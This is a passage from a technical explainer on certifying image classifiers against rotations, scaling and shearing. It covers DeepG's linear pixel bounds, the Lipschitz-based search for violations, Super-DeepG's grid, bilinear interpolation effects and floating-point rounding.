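| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1,000 | 65% | 7.58 | 65% | 1.90 |
| MNIST, scaling up to 2% | 1,000 | 99% | 0.16 | 99% | 0.063 |
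| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 1,000 | 75% | 0.83 | 75% | 0.20 |
| MNIST, shearing up to 2% | 1,000 | 100% | 0.16 | 100% | 0.065 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 100 | 69% | 0.71 | 69% | 0.18 |

No certified rate changed, and the total time fell to between about a ninth and two fifths of its previous value. The rates come from 100 pictures per experiment, so a difference of less than one percentage point could not appear. All six transformations have a single parameter, so the results are weak evidence about combinations of three or four transformations, where the same number of samples has to cover a box with more dimensions.

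The later shift makes any candidate sound, but Cohen and colleagues report that leaving out the fit loses a significant amount of precision. The shift can't correct a bad slope. In the running example, suppose the sample at 0.7 had been missing. The best lower line would then pass through the samples at 0.1 and 0.5, with a slope of −0.475 instead of −0.90. At 0.7 it would be 0.255 too high. Shifting it down enough to correct this one error would put it at 0.59 in the middle of the box, where the original candidate lies at 0.72.

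In that example the box is 45 degrees wide and the curve bends sharply, so one missing sample changes the slope a great deal. The boxes in the experiments are much narrower. Even the preimage of an MNIST picture's corner pixel, about 19 pixel spacings from the centre, moves only about two spacings within a 6-degree sub-box and about 0.17 within half a degree. Over such short distances the pixel value function has at most a few smooth pieces, often nearly straight, so ten points are enough to find a good slope.

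DeepG's own convergence experiment is harder to interpret, because Balunović and colleagues varied the number of samples together with the tolerance ε, which controls how precisely the later step measures the violation. They combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with scaling of up to 5%. The gap is the average distance between the final lower and upper bounds, and the time is for computing the bounds:

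| Samples | ε | Seconds | Certified | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 54.8% | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 96.5% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4.9 | 97.8% | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 46.1 | 98.2% | 0.005 |

The increase from 54.8% to 96.5% came from changing the tolerance alone, since the number of samples stayed at 100. Using a hundred times as many samples and a far smaller tolerance together then added only 1.7 percentage points. At least for this pair of transformations, 100 samples were already nearly enough.

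### What the average gap leaves out

In the same table, cutting the average gap from 0.032 to 0.010 made a very large difference to the certified rate, but then halving it made almost none. The average gap is therefore an imperfect proxy for what the user wants, which is a successful proof.

A network verifier needs the lowest value that a weighted sum of pixels can take anywhere in the box. How useful a bound on one pixel is depends on the other pixels in the sum. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.25 + 0.5θ² for θ between 0 and 1. The linear lower bound with the smallest average gap is 0.125 + 0.5θ, which touches the curve at θ = 0.5. Its average gap is 0.042, a quarter of that of the constant bound 0.25. But if a network unit's only input is this pixel, the sloping bound guarantees only that the input is at least 0.125, while the constant bound gives its exact minimum, 0.25.

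If the unit also adds a second pixel with the value 0.75 − 0.5θ, θ cancels under the sloping bound and the sum is at least 0.875, which is again exact. The constant bound guarantees only that the sum is at least 0.5. The better bound for the first pixel therefore depends on which other pixels the unit reads and with what weights, but DeepG's objective contains no information about the network.

Balunović and colleagues describe their bounds as optimal in terms of volume. This is right for a single pixel, because the average gap between the function and the bound, times the size of the box, is the area or volume between them. For a whole picture, the volume depends at each κ on the product of the distances between all the pixels' lower and upper bounds, and minimizing the average of each distance does not necessarily minimize the average of their product.

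Treating the pixels separately also keeps the problem manageable. With a single transformation parameter, each fit has two unknowns. The user can verify several networks with the same bounds. A criterion that included the network would require one large optimisation over all the pixels, and the bounds would be specific to that network.

The experiments of Batten and colleagues show that area and certified rate can be only loosely connected. Their bounds with several segments always enclose a smaller area than single lines do, but on a small two-layer network both certified the same share of 50 MNIST digits, 24% under scaling and 16% under translation. The transformations in these tests were so small that the pixel value functions were almost straight, so extra segments could improve the bounds only slightly. Batten and colleagues also tested single linear bounds with VENUS, a more precise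 verifier than DeepPoly, and added the constraint that pixel values stay within their normal range. For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees, these changes raised the certified rate from DeepG's 87.8% to 90.8% without changing the criterion for fitting the lines.

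## Correcting the candidate with a Lipschitz bound

The candidate line 1.07 − 0.90φ is too high at φ = 0, an angle that DeepG did not sample. Sampling that angle would have exposed the error, but however many angles are sampled, a similar error could remain between them. The documentation of the public *DeepG* program, developed by SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, lists a "sanity check for soundness" on sampled parameter values. Such a check can catch a programming mistake, but a proof also needs a limit on how fast the pixel value can change between samples.

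### The violation function

For a candidate lower bound w·κ + b, the violation function is

f(κ) = w·κ + b − p(κ).

The violation function is positive where the candidate lies above the pixel value, and so fails as a lower bound, and negative where the candidate lies below it. The linear program ensures that the function is never positive at the samples. For a candidate upper bound, the violation function is p(κ) − w′·κ − b′, and everything else works the same way.

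Lowering the candidate by the maximum of f over the sub-box would give the highest sound bound with that slope. Batten and colleagues point out that the exact maximum is hard to compute because f is neither concave nor smooth. It can have a separate peak in each interpolation cell that the preimage crosses. DeepG therefore searches for a number that is guaranteed to be at least the maximum and is at most slightly above it.

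Sampling f gives only a lower bound on its maximum. An upper bound comes from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast f can change. As the angle changes, the preimage of pixel (5, 1) moves along its circle at 2.55 pixel spacings per radian. The interpolated value changes by at most 1 per spacing horizontally and at most 1 vertically, so it changes by at most √2 per spacing in any direction. The pixel value can therefore change by at most 3.6 per radian. The candidate's slope adds 0.9, which gives a rough Lipschitz constant of 4.5 for f.

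At the samples 0.2 and 0.4, f is −0.08 and −0.21. If f rose from the first value and fell to the second as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows, it would peak at 0.305, so the violation between the samples cannot be larger than that. This bound is proven but far too loose to be useful, since lowering the line by 0.305 would lose most of the precision gained by fitting it. DeepG must therefore evaluate f at more points, preferably concentrated where f might be large.

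### From one point to a whole search cell

DeepG divides the sub-box into search cells, smaller boxes that it uses only to look for the largest violation. Suppose a search cell has the centre c and the width hᵢ in parameter i, and that the partial derivative of f with respect to κᵢ never exceeds Gᵢ in size anywhere in the cell. Along the straight path from c to another point κ of the cell, the change in parameter i can raise f by at most Gᵢ·|κᵢ − cᵢ|. No point of the cell is further than hᵢ/2 from the centre in that parameter, so adding up the parameters gives

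f(κ) ≤ f(c) + ½ · Σ Gᵢhᵢ for every κ in the search cell.

A single evaluation, together with the gradient bounds Gᵢ, thus limits the violation at infinitely many parameter values.

The derivation assumes that f has a derivative along the path, which fails where the preimage crosses from one interpolation cell to another. If such crossings are isolated, the inequality still holds, because f is continuous there and its total change is the sum of the changes on either side. A path that runs exactly along the border between two cells is harder to handle, because f may have no gradient at any point of it. Batten and colleagues prove that the inequality holds even then, provided that the Gᵢ cover all the points where f has a gradient.

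They also give the inequality with the full width hᵢ instead of half of it. This version holds for an evaluation at any point of the cell, including a corner, which can be a full width from the opposite side. Evaluating at the centre halves the allowance, and their search uses this tighter form.

DeepG finds the Gᵢ by applying interval arithmetic to the derivatives over all the interpolation cells that the preimage can reach. The Gᵢ bound the difference between the candidate's slope and the pixel value's slope. On a small search cell where the pixel value is nearly linear and the candidate runs parallel to it, this difference is close to zero, so one evaluation can be enough for the whole cell.

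### Searching for the largest violation

The search is a branch-and-bound procedure, which splits the domain into ever smaller parts and discards those that can't affect the answer. Balunović and colleagues describe it as follows, where ε is the tolerance the user chooses.

1. DeepG treats the whole sub-box as one search cell. It evaluates f at the centre, records the value as the largest found so far, f_max, and computes the cell's upper bound from the inequality.
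2. It places the cell in a priority queue, a list that always returns the entry with the highest upper bound first.
3. It takes out the first cell and cuts it into two or more parts.
4. For each part it evaluates f at the new centre, raises f_max if the value is larger, and computes new gradient bounds and a new upper bound. If the upper bound exceeds f_max + ε, the part goes into the queue. Otherwise DeepG discards it.
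5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no upper bound in the queue exceeds f_max + ε, and returns f_max + ε.

The result, f_max + ε, is never less than the maximum of f. When DeepG discards a cell, f is at most f_max + ε everywhere in it, and f_max can only grow afterwards. The cells left at the end satisfy the same bound. The result exceeds the maximum by at most ε, because f_max is a value that f takes. The search ends because the allowance ½ · Σ Gᵢhᵢ eventually drops below ε as the cells shrink.

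The pixel with the value 0.25 + 0.5θ², for θ between 0 and 1, can serve as a small example again. Suppose that DeepG has sampled it only at 0.2 and 0.8. The best line through these samples is 0.17 + 0.5θ. It is too high between them, and f(θ) = −0.08 + 0.5θ − 0.5θ² has its maximum of 0.045 at θ = 0.5. With ε = 0.02, the first evaluation happens to hit this maximum, so DeepG can discard any cell whose upper bound is at most 0.065. On the left half of the range, the search runs like this:

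| Search cell | f at the centre | Gradient bound | Upper bound | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.295 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.139 | split |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.5 | 0.037 | discard |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.25 | 0.068 | split |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.043 | discard |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.125 | 0.051 | discard |

The right half is a mirror image, and the whole search takes 11 evaluations. The upper bounds improve as the cells get smaller, both because the cells are narrower and because the derivative varies less within them, which shrinks the gradient bounds.

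With several parameters, DeepG multiplies the length of each edge of a cell by the gradient bound for that parameter and cuts the edge with the largest product. The usual rule is to cut the longest edge, but length alone is a poor guide here, if only because an angle is a larger number in degrees than in radians. Suppose one edge has length 0.1 and gradient bound 1, and another has length 0.02 and gradient bound 20. They contribute 0.05 and 0.2 to the upper bound. Halving the longer edge would remove 0.025, while halving the shorter one would remove 0.1, even before any improvement in the gradient bounds.

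DeepG also uses the signs of the derivatives to shrink cells. If the gradient analysis proves that f never decreases in some parameter anywhere in the cell, f reaches its maximum on the face where that parameter is largest. DeepG can then replace the cell with this face, which has one dimension fewer. If f never increases, DeepG can use the opposite face. With a single parameter, the face is an endpoint, and evaluating f there gives the exact maximum over the cell. In the example above, the derivative 0.5 − θ is never negative on the left half and never positive on the right half, so both halves shrink to the point 0.5 after the first cut and the search ends. Brightness always allows this reduction because it enters the pixel value as + β. The derivative of f in β is therefore constant, and DeepG can fix β at one end of its interval from the start.

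Balunović and colleagues report that the edge rule and the reduction to faces make the search converge faster than the standard method. Batten and colleagues use a similar search, but they evaluate f at four evenly spaced points per cell and split every unsettled cell in each round instead of only the worst one. Their procedure returns the largest value found, without ε, so a program has to add ε before using the result to shift a bound.

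### Why the shifted line is sound

Let M be any number that f does not exceed on the sub-box, such as f_max + ε. Then for every κ in the sub-box

w·κ + b − p(κ) ≤ M,

and moving terms across gives

w·κ + (b − M) ≤ p(κ).

This is the definition of a sound lower bound, with b − M in place of b. The argument does not depend on the samples, so the shifted line is sound no matter how few of them DeepG used to fit it.

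For pixel (5, 1), Balunović and colleagues run the search with ε = 0.02 and find a violation of 0.08. The true maximum therefore lies between 0.08 and 0.10. They lower the line by 0.08 + 0.02, and 1.07 − 0.90φ becomes

0.97 − 0.90φ,

which is a sound lower bound for all angles from 0 to π/4. The shift raises the average gap at the five samples from 0.092 to 0.192. Most of this increase is unavoidable for a line with this slope, since the candidate really is 0.08 too high somewhere. At most 0.02 of it comes from the tolerance.

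The paper is slightly inconsistent about where ε enters. The value returned by the printed algorithm already includes it, but the text treats that value as f_max and subtracts ε again. A program that followed both exactly would subtract ε twice, making the bound less precise but still sound.

### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

Balunović and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal. Their Theorem 1 makes this exact. Let A(w, b) be the average gap between the pixel value function and a linear lower bound over the sub-box, let (w*, b*) be the sound bound that minimises it, and let (w, b) be DeepG's final bound after P random samples and a search with tolerance ε. For every δ > 0 there is a number of samples beyond which, with high probability,

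|A(w, b) − A(w*, b*)| < δ + ε.

The same holds for upper bounds. Roughly speaking, when the samples are dense, the candidate can cross the function only slightly between them, so the necessary shift tends to zero. The average over the samples also approaches the average over the sub-box, which leaves ε as the only loss. In the small example above, DeepG's final line under the printed algorithm is 0.105 + 0.5θ and the best sound line is 0.125 + 0.5θ, so the loss is exactly the tolerance of 0.02.

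The theorem compares DeepG's bound only with other single linear bounds. If the pixel value rises and falls several times within the sub-box, even the best linear bound is far from it, and more samples do not help. The theorem also does not give the number of samples needed for a given δ. It covers only the average gap for one pixel, not the certified rate. The "high probability" applies only to the bound's tightness, since the soundness proof does not depend on chance.

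In DeepG's convergence experiment with rotation and scaling, the tolerance became 10,000 times smaller between the first and last rows of results, while the time rose only by a factor of 42. Part of that increase must come from the larger linear programs. A uniform grid over two parameters would need about 100 million times as many cells for the same change in tolerance, so the adaptive search evidently leaves most of the sub-box coarse.

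Under the printed algorithm, each final line lies at least ε away from the pixel value at the centre of the sub-box. In the first row of that experiment, ε = 0.1, so the lower and upper lines would be at least 0.2 apart on average, but Balunović and colleagues report an average distance of 0.032. The program probably shifts each line by the largest upper bound it has proved, as their text suggests, and not by the full f_max + ε. In the small example, the shift would then be 0.051 instead of 0.065. For a pixel that stays black throughout, no shift is necessary.

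### A grid in place of the search

Branch-and-bound is poorly suited to a graphics processor because each cut depends on the result of the previous one, and every pixel needs a different sequence of cuts. In Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues replace the search with a uniform grid that the processor evaluates in one pass.

For a single parameter, they divide a sub-box of a given width into N equal search cells and evaluate f at all N centres. If L is a Lipschitz constant for f on the whole sub-box, then every point lies within width/(2N) of a centre, and

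f(κ) ≤ (largest value at a centre) + L · width/(2N).

The last term is at most ε if

N ≥ L · width/(2ε).

With this many cells, the correction meets the same tolerance ε as DeepG. In the small example, L = 0.5, the width is 1 and ε = 0.02, which gives 13 cells. That is only slightly more than the 11 evaluations the adaptive search needs without the reduction to faces, and a graphics processor can evaluate all 13 cells at once.

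For rotations of MNIST digits in sub-boxes of one degree, Cohen and colleagues use L = 29 and ε = 0.001. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so N must be at least 29 · 0.01745/0.002, or about 253. They list 247 because they rounded one degree to 0.017 radians. For sub-boxes of 6 degrees and ε = 0.0001, they list 14,500 instead of about 15,184, apparently because they rounded 0.105 radians to 0.1. The bounds are still sound in both cases as long as the program computes the correction from the true width. With 247 cells, the last term is then 0.001025 instead of 0.001.

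L = 29 is the largest value that Cohen and colleagues observed for any pixel in their test images. Most pixels change much more slowly. Even the rough constant for pixel (5, 1) was 4.5, and with that constant and 247 cells, the bound would exceed the largest value at a centre by only 0.00016. Super-DeepG computes a separate Lipschitz constant for each search cell, using a program by Batten and colleagues, rather than applying the worst pixel's constant to every pixel. With d parameters the grid has Nᵈ cells, which limits the approach to transformations with few parameters.

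The result is a large gain in speed. The times below cover the whole certification of a picture, including the network verifier:

| Data and range | DeepG: certified, seconds | Super-DeepG: certified, seconds | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30°, 1° sub-boxes | 98%, 210.72 | 98%, 0.40 | 527 |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30°, 6° sub-boxes | 86%, 48.38 | 86%, 1.14 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65%, 2,389.70 | 65%, 7.58 | 315 |
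| MNIST, scaling up to 2% | 98%, 4.25 | 99%, 0.16 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 69%, 248.13 | 75%, 0.83 | 299 |
| MNIST, shearing up to 2% | 98%, 4.30 | 100%, 0.16 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 69%, 278.29 | 69%, 0.71 | 392 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 98%, 460.93 | 98%, 1.34 | 344 |

The highest ratio Cohen and colleagues report is 526, but the two programs ran on very different hardware. Super-DeepG ran on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, while DeepG ran on a 20-core Intel processor inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment. Cohen and colleagues note that DeepG was slower there than in its original publication, which they attribute to the container and the weaker processor.

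The difference can be large. In Yang and colleagues' comparison with FGV, DeepG took 78 seconds per picture for the same range of CIFAR-10 rotations, not 2,390. By that time, Super-DeepG would be about 10 times faster, not 315. The two groups may have used different settings, so both ratios are uncertain. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the grid, because Super-DeepG replaces the linear programming solver and uses a different network verifier, which may account for some of the small differences in certified rates. The table does support the claim that the one-pass correction loses no certificates in these tests, since Super-DeepG's rate is at least as high in every row.

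### Rounding errors

The soundness proof treats every quantity as an exact real number. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round after almost every operation. Balunović, Batten, Cohen and their colleagues do not discuss this rounding when they derive their bounds, so their papers establish soundness only in exact arithmetic. SRI Lab's documentation describes settings for the tolerance ε and the number of samples in the sanity check, but none for rounding.

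Rounding can affect the value of f at a centre, the gradient bounds and the final subtraction. A small error in any of them could leave part of the line above the true pixel value. In double precision, one operation has a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶. In single precision, which is common on graphics processors, the limit is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so one rounding can shift a coordinate 19 pixel spacings from the centre by about a millionth of a spacing, and change the pixel value by a similar amount.

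Such errors are tiny compared with a tolerance of 0.001, but ε does not reliably cover them. If DeepG has reduced a search cell to an endpoint and shifts the line by the exact value there, the line touches the pixel value and has no slack. With ε = 0.00001, the smallest tolerance in DeepG's convergence experiment, a few single-precision rounding errors would also add up to a noticeable fraction of ε.

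One remedy is to round outward at every step, so that each interval's lower end goes down and its upper end goes up. Another is to prove a limit on the total rounding error and lower the line by that much more. In single precision, an extra 0.00001 might be enough and would hardly loosen the bounds. uiuc-arc's *DeepJ*, a related program that computes Lipschitz constants for networks under perturbations such as rotation and haze, already includes a version that is sound in floating-point arithmetic.

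Even perfectly rounded pixel bounds would not guarantee a correct certificate, because the network and its verifier also use floating-point numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters for certificates against noise. He used a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and is formally proved correct, but the proof assumes that the network computes exactly too. For each of three networks, he found pairs of images that the network classified differently, although the certifier had declared one of them robust at the distance between them. In single precision, these distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any change of practical interest. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, he searched the ordinary test images for false certificates and found none.

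The result changed when Murray altered the weights. He added a bias of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. In single precision it increased the rounding errors about a million times, although the network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

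Murray did not test geometric transformations, so these numbers do not measure the risk for DeepG. They suggest that rounding is unlikely to invalidate a certificate for an ordinarily trained network, but that someone who controls the weights could exploit it. DeepG uses the verifier ERAN for its second stage. Murray names ERAN as the only other public verifier he knows of that is sound in floating-point arithmetic for networks of this size. But ERAN runs only after DeepG has computed the pixel bounds. If rounding has made the enclosure slightly too small, ERAN correctly verifies a region that may omit some of the transformed pictures. By Murray's account, auto_LiRPA, which Super-DeepG uses for its second stage, would not protect against rounding errors even in that stage.

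## What bilinear interpolation does to the bounds

The Lipschitz correction makes a candidate bound sound, but the bound is still linear and cannot exactly match a nonlinear function. Bilinear interpolation makes the pixel value function nonlinear in two ways. The formula within each interpolation cell includes the product of the two coordinates, and the slope can change abruptly at the border between two cells.

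### The product term

Let x and y be the position of the preimage within its cell, each running from 0 to 1. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) writes the interpolated value in the form

A + Bx + Cy + Dxy.

Under translation, x and y change linearly with the shifts, so a linear bound can match the first three terms exactly. Any unavoidable gap comes from the product term Dxy. Its coefficient, D = p₀₀ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₁₁, is the sum of the pixel values at one pair of opposite corners minus the sum at the other pair. Here p₁₀, for example, is the pixel value at the corner x = 1, y = 0.

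With pixel values between 0 and 1, the worst case is a cell coloured like a checkerboard, with 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two. A diagonal line one pixel wide contains such cells. The interpolated value is then

f(x, y) = 1 − x − y + 2xy.

Suppose the two shifts can each vary by one pixel, so the preimage can be anywhere in the cell. A sound lower plane is at most 0 at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), because f is 0 there. The centre of the cell lies halfway between these corners, so the plane is at most 0 there too. Similarly, a sound upper plane is at least 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where f is 1, so it is at least 1 at the centre. A plane's average height over the cell is its height at the centre, so the two planes are at least 1 apart on average. The constants 0 and 1 achieve this gap, so for this pixel linear bounds are no better than an interval bound.

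The same argument works for any cell and gives a smallest average gap of |D|/2:

| Corner values p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁, p₁₁ | D | Gap between the best planes | Width of the interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 (a vertical edge) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (the corner of a bright area) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (a checkerboard) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Diagonal edges, corners and thin diagonal strokes therefore loosen the bounds, but high contrast alone does not. A sharp edge along the pixel grid has no product term, so linear bounds match it exactly within the cell.

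If the shifts cover only an h × k part of the cell, the gap between the planes shrinks to |D|hk/2. In the quarter of the checkerboard cell next to the corner (0, 0), the best planes are 0.25 apart and the interval bound is 0.5 wide. In a square of the same size around the centre, the gap and the interval width are both 0.25. The surface is a saddle and nearly flat there, so sloping planes are no tighter than the interval bound.

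The product term is easier to handle with interval bounds. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* computes an interval for each pixel value under distortions that move every pixel separately by a limited distance. Its Lemma 5.1 shows that the smallest and largest values within a cell occur on the boundary of the part that the preimage can reach. For a fixed x, the value is linear in y, so moving to the boundary in one vertical direction never lowers the value, and moving in the other never raises it. For shifts, the reachable part of the cell is a rectangle and the value is linear along each side, so the values at the four corners give the exact interval.

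### One shift instead of two

The product term also disappears when only one coordinate varies. If the picture can shift only horizontally, y is fixed. At y = 0.25, for example, the checkerboard cell gives f = 0.75 − 0.5x. As long as the preimage stays in this cell, the pixel value is exactly linear in the shift, so the lower and upper bounds can both equal it, leaving no gap. The same is true of horizontal shearing, which also leaves y unchanged.

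However, having a single parameter does not guarantee this, because a diagonal shift changes x and y together. Along the line x = y, the checkerboard value is 1 − 2x + 2x², which falls from 1 to 0.5 and rises back to 1. The best upper and lower lines are the constants 1 and 0.5, so half of the loss remains. Rotation and scaling also usually change both coordinates, which makes the pixel value vary nonlinearly within a cell even over distances so short that the preimage's path is nearly straight.

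### Kinks between cells

The border between two neighbouring cells runs through two original pixels. On the border, all other pixels have weight zero, so the formulas of both cells give the same average of these two pixels, and the value does not jump. Moving into either cell gives some weight to the pixels on its far side. If those are brighter on one side and darker on the other, the slope changes at the border and the function has no derivative there.

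If three pixels in a row have the values 0, 1 and 0, and the preimage moves along the row, the interpolated value rises to 1 with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1, so its graph has a kink at the middle pixel. With the values 0, 0.5 and 1 there would be no kink, because the slope is 0.5 on both sides.

The value of pixel (5, 1) of the handwritten digit, as a function of the angle, has two kinks between 0 and π/4. They occur where the pixel's preimage crosses a horizontal border, at about 0.43 radians, and a vertical one, at about 0.74. The values that Balunović and colleagues give for their sampled angles fit the first crossing, falling by 0.05 between 0.2 and 0.4 radians but by 0.35 between 0.5 and 0.7. As they point out, the function is still curved between the kinks because of the product term.

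The gaps caused by a kink and by the product term depend differently on how far the preimage moves. The table compares the smallest average gap for two paths, one along the diagonal through the centre of a checkerboard cell and the other centred on the peak of the tent.

| Length of the path, in pixel spacings | Checkerboard cell | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

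Halving the length of the path divides the looseness from the product term by four, but the looseness from a kink only by two. Over short paths, kinks are therefore the main source of looseness for the pixels that have one. Fewer pixels have one, though, because a shorter path is less likely to cross a border.

### A Lipschitz constant without a gradient everywhere

Kinks also complicate the correction, because it relies on gradient bounds for the violation function f, which has no gradient at a kink. Batten and colleagues deal with this in two steps.

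Their Proposition 2 states that f is neither convex nor smooth, but that it is Lipschitz continuous. There are constants L₁, …, L_d, one for each parameter, such that

|f(κ) − f(κ′)| ≤ Σ Lₘ·|κₘ − κ′ₘ| for all κ and κ′ in the parameter box.

This follows because f is built from functions that each have a limited rate of change: the inverse transformation, the interpolation, the change of contrast and brightness, and the linear bound.

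Proposition 3 shows that the constant Lₘ can be the largest absolute value of the partial derivative ∂f/∂κₘ over the points where f is differentiable. To prove it, Batten and colleagues treat f along the straight path from κ to κ′ as a function of one variable. This function is Lipschitz, so it is differentiable except on a set of length zero, and its total change is the integral of its derivative. The change therefore cannot exceed the largest derivative along the path.

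That finishes the proof unless the path runs along a border between cells, where f can have a derivative in the path's direction but no gradient. Batten and colleagues handle this case with Jordan and Dimakis's lemma that directional derivatives at such points are never larger than those computed from gradients elsewhere in the region. The reason is that f has a gradient at almost every point of nearly every parallel path. Because f is continuous, the change in f along these paths approaches the change along the original path as they move closer to it.

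In the tent example, the slopes are 1 and −1, so L = 1, which holds even for two points on opposite sides of the peak. But L has to cover the slopes on both sides of a cell border. If the row has the values 0, 0.2 and 1, a program that used only the first cell would compute L = 0.2, which is too small for the second cell, where the slope is 0.8.

The Clarke derivative is defined even at kinks, where it contains every slope between the limits from the two sides. At the peak of the tent, it is the interval from −1 to 1. uiuc-arc's DeepJ computes Lipschitz constants from sound bounds on Clarke derivatives.

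### Computing the gradient bounds

Within one cell, the horizontal slope of the interpolation is B + Dy, which lies between the pixel differences along the bottom and top sides. The vertical slope lies between the differences along the left and right sides. For the checkerboard, both slopes range from −1 to 1.

PWL computes such an interval for every cell that the preimage can reach and takes the smallest interval that contains them all. If the slopes lie in [0.2, 0.4] in one cell and in [−0.9, −0.6] in the next, the result is [−0.9, 0.4]. PWL then combines this interval with the speed of the preimage to convert slopes per pixel spacing into slopes per radian. Interval arithmetic loses some precision here because the steepest slope and the highest speed may not occur at the same angle.

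Kinks slow the search for the largest violation because of the merged interval. On a smooth stretch, the gradient bound for f can approach zero as a search cell shrinks. If the search cell contains a kink, the bound cannot fall below half of the jump in slope, however small the cell is. The search then needs much narrower cells near the kink than elsewhere, unless it can discard them because f is clearly below its maximum there.

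If the gradient bound is too small, the correction can also be too small and the final bound unsound. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) rewrote PWL to cover changes of camera angle. In the gradient computation, they added half-pixel corrections and included parameter values that PWL had omitted when looking for the largest gradient. For rotation, they list four candidates: the two ends of the range and two angles that may lie inside it. The omitted values are probably these inner angles, where the horizontal or vertical speed of the preimage peaks.

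A program that checks only the ends of an angle range underestimates a speed that peaks in the middle. The error is at most 0.14% for a 6-degree range, but up to 13% for a 60-degree range. Search cells are usually much narrower than 6 degrees, so this omission alone is unlikely to have invalidated many bounds. Super-DeepG by Cohen and colleagues relies on PWL's program, so it may share the problem. Durand and colleagues also compared their own constants with slopes measured on densely sampled pixel curves. This test can reveal that a constant is too small, but can't prove that it is large enough.

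Their derivation is also looser because it bounds the gradient of f by the size of the line's slope plus the size of the pixel value's slope. If the line has slope −0.9 and the pixel value's slope lies between −1.0 and −0.8, this bound is 1.9, although the two slopes never differ by more than 0.1. The larger constant is still sound, but the search needs more steps to reach the same tolerance.

### How large the constants are

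A rough estimate for rotation needs only the position of the preimage and the contrast around it. If the preimage is at (u, v), measured in pixel spacings from the centre of the picture, a rotation moves it horizontally at |v| spacings per radian and vertically at |u|. If neighbouring pixels there differ by at most c, the pixel value changes by at most

c·(|u| + |v|) per radian.

The sum |u| + |v| is between 1 and √2 times the distance to the centre. If a preimage 10 spacings from the centre moves straight across a black-and-white edge, the pixel value changes by 10 per radian of rotation, or 0.17 per degree.

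The largest possible rate occurs at a corner pixel with c = 1. In a 28×28 image the corner is at (13.5, 13.5), so the limit is 27. For a 32×32 image the limit is 31. Scaling moves the preimage at about the same speed as rotation, and shearing moves it at |v| spacings per unit of the shearing factor. The table compares these limits with the largest constants that Cohen and colleagues observed in their test images. All values are per radian for rotation and per unit of the factor for scaling and shearing.

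| Data and transformation | Largest possible rate of a pixel value | Largest constant observed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 27 | 29.00 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 31 | 22.20 |
| MNIST, scaling | 28 | 29.41 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 32 | 50.67 |
| MNIST, shearing | 13.5 | 19.12 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing | 15.5 | 26.31 |

Most of the observed constants are larger than any pixel value's own rate, which is possible because the slope of the candidate line also contributes to the constant. With one parameter, the line passes through two samples and cannot be steeper than the pixel value's largest rate, so the constant can be up to twice that rate. All six observed values are within this limit. Under shearing, the preimage moves at a constant speed, so interval arithmetic loses no precision, and the excess of 5.6 for MNIST and 10.8 for CIFAR-10 most likely comes from the slope of the line.

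The constant for rotation is higher for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, even though MNIST images are smaller. Most pixels in handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, so c is often close to 1, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be more alike.

Methods without linear bounds need similar Lipschitz constants. *TSS* (2020), which uses randomised smoothing, bounds the squared distance between a picture rotated by an arbitrary angle and the nearest of its sampled rotations. Its algorithm determines which original pixels each preimage's path covers and computes a Lipschitz constant from them. That constant applies to the whole picture, while DeepG and its successors need one for each pixel.

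### Edges, distance and padding

Pixels far from the centre and near sharp edges get the loosest bounds. The same rotation moves a distant preimage further, so it crosses more borders and the pixel value has more kinks. Within a cell, the loss from the product term grows with the square of the path length. High contrast allows a larger D and larger jumps in slope. Distance and contrast also raise the Lipschitz constant, so with a fixed number of search cells the correction needs a larger allowance. A distant pixel in a uniform area has none of these problems. For example, the corners of an MNIST picture are normally black and remain black under a small rotation, so their bounds are exact.

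Padding can create sharp edges where the picture has none. Cohen and colleagues, too, treat everything outside the picture as black. The interpolated value then falls to 0 over one pixel spacing beyond the border. This keeps the function continuous, but it turns the border of a bright photograph into a high-contrast edge farthest from the centre. MNIST's black margins prevent this. Rotation moves a preimage across the border of a CIFAR-10 picture at no more than 15.5 spacings per radian. When the picture shrinks, a corner pixel's preimage leaves through two sides at once, and the pixel's value can fall twice as fast. This may partly explain why CIFAR-10's constant is so much higher for scaling than for rotation.

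Durand and colleagues tested five kinds of padding on CIFAR-10 with a camera that turns sideways. The table gives the percentage of pictures certified:

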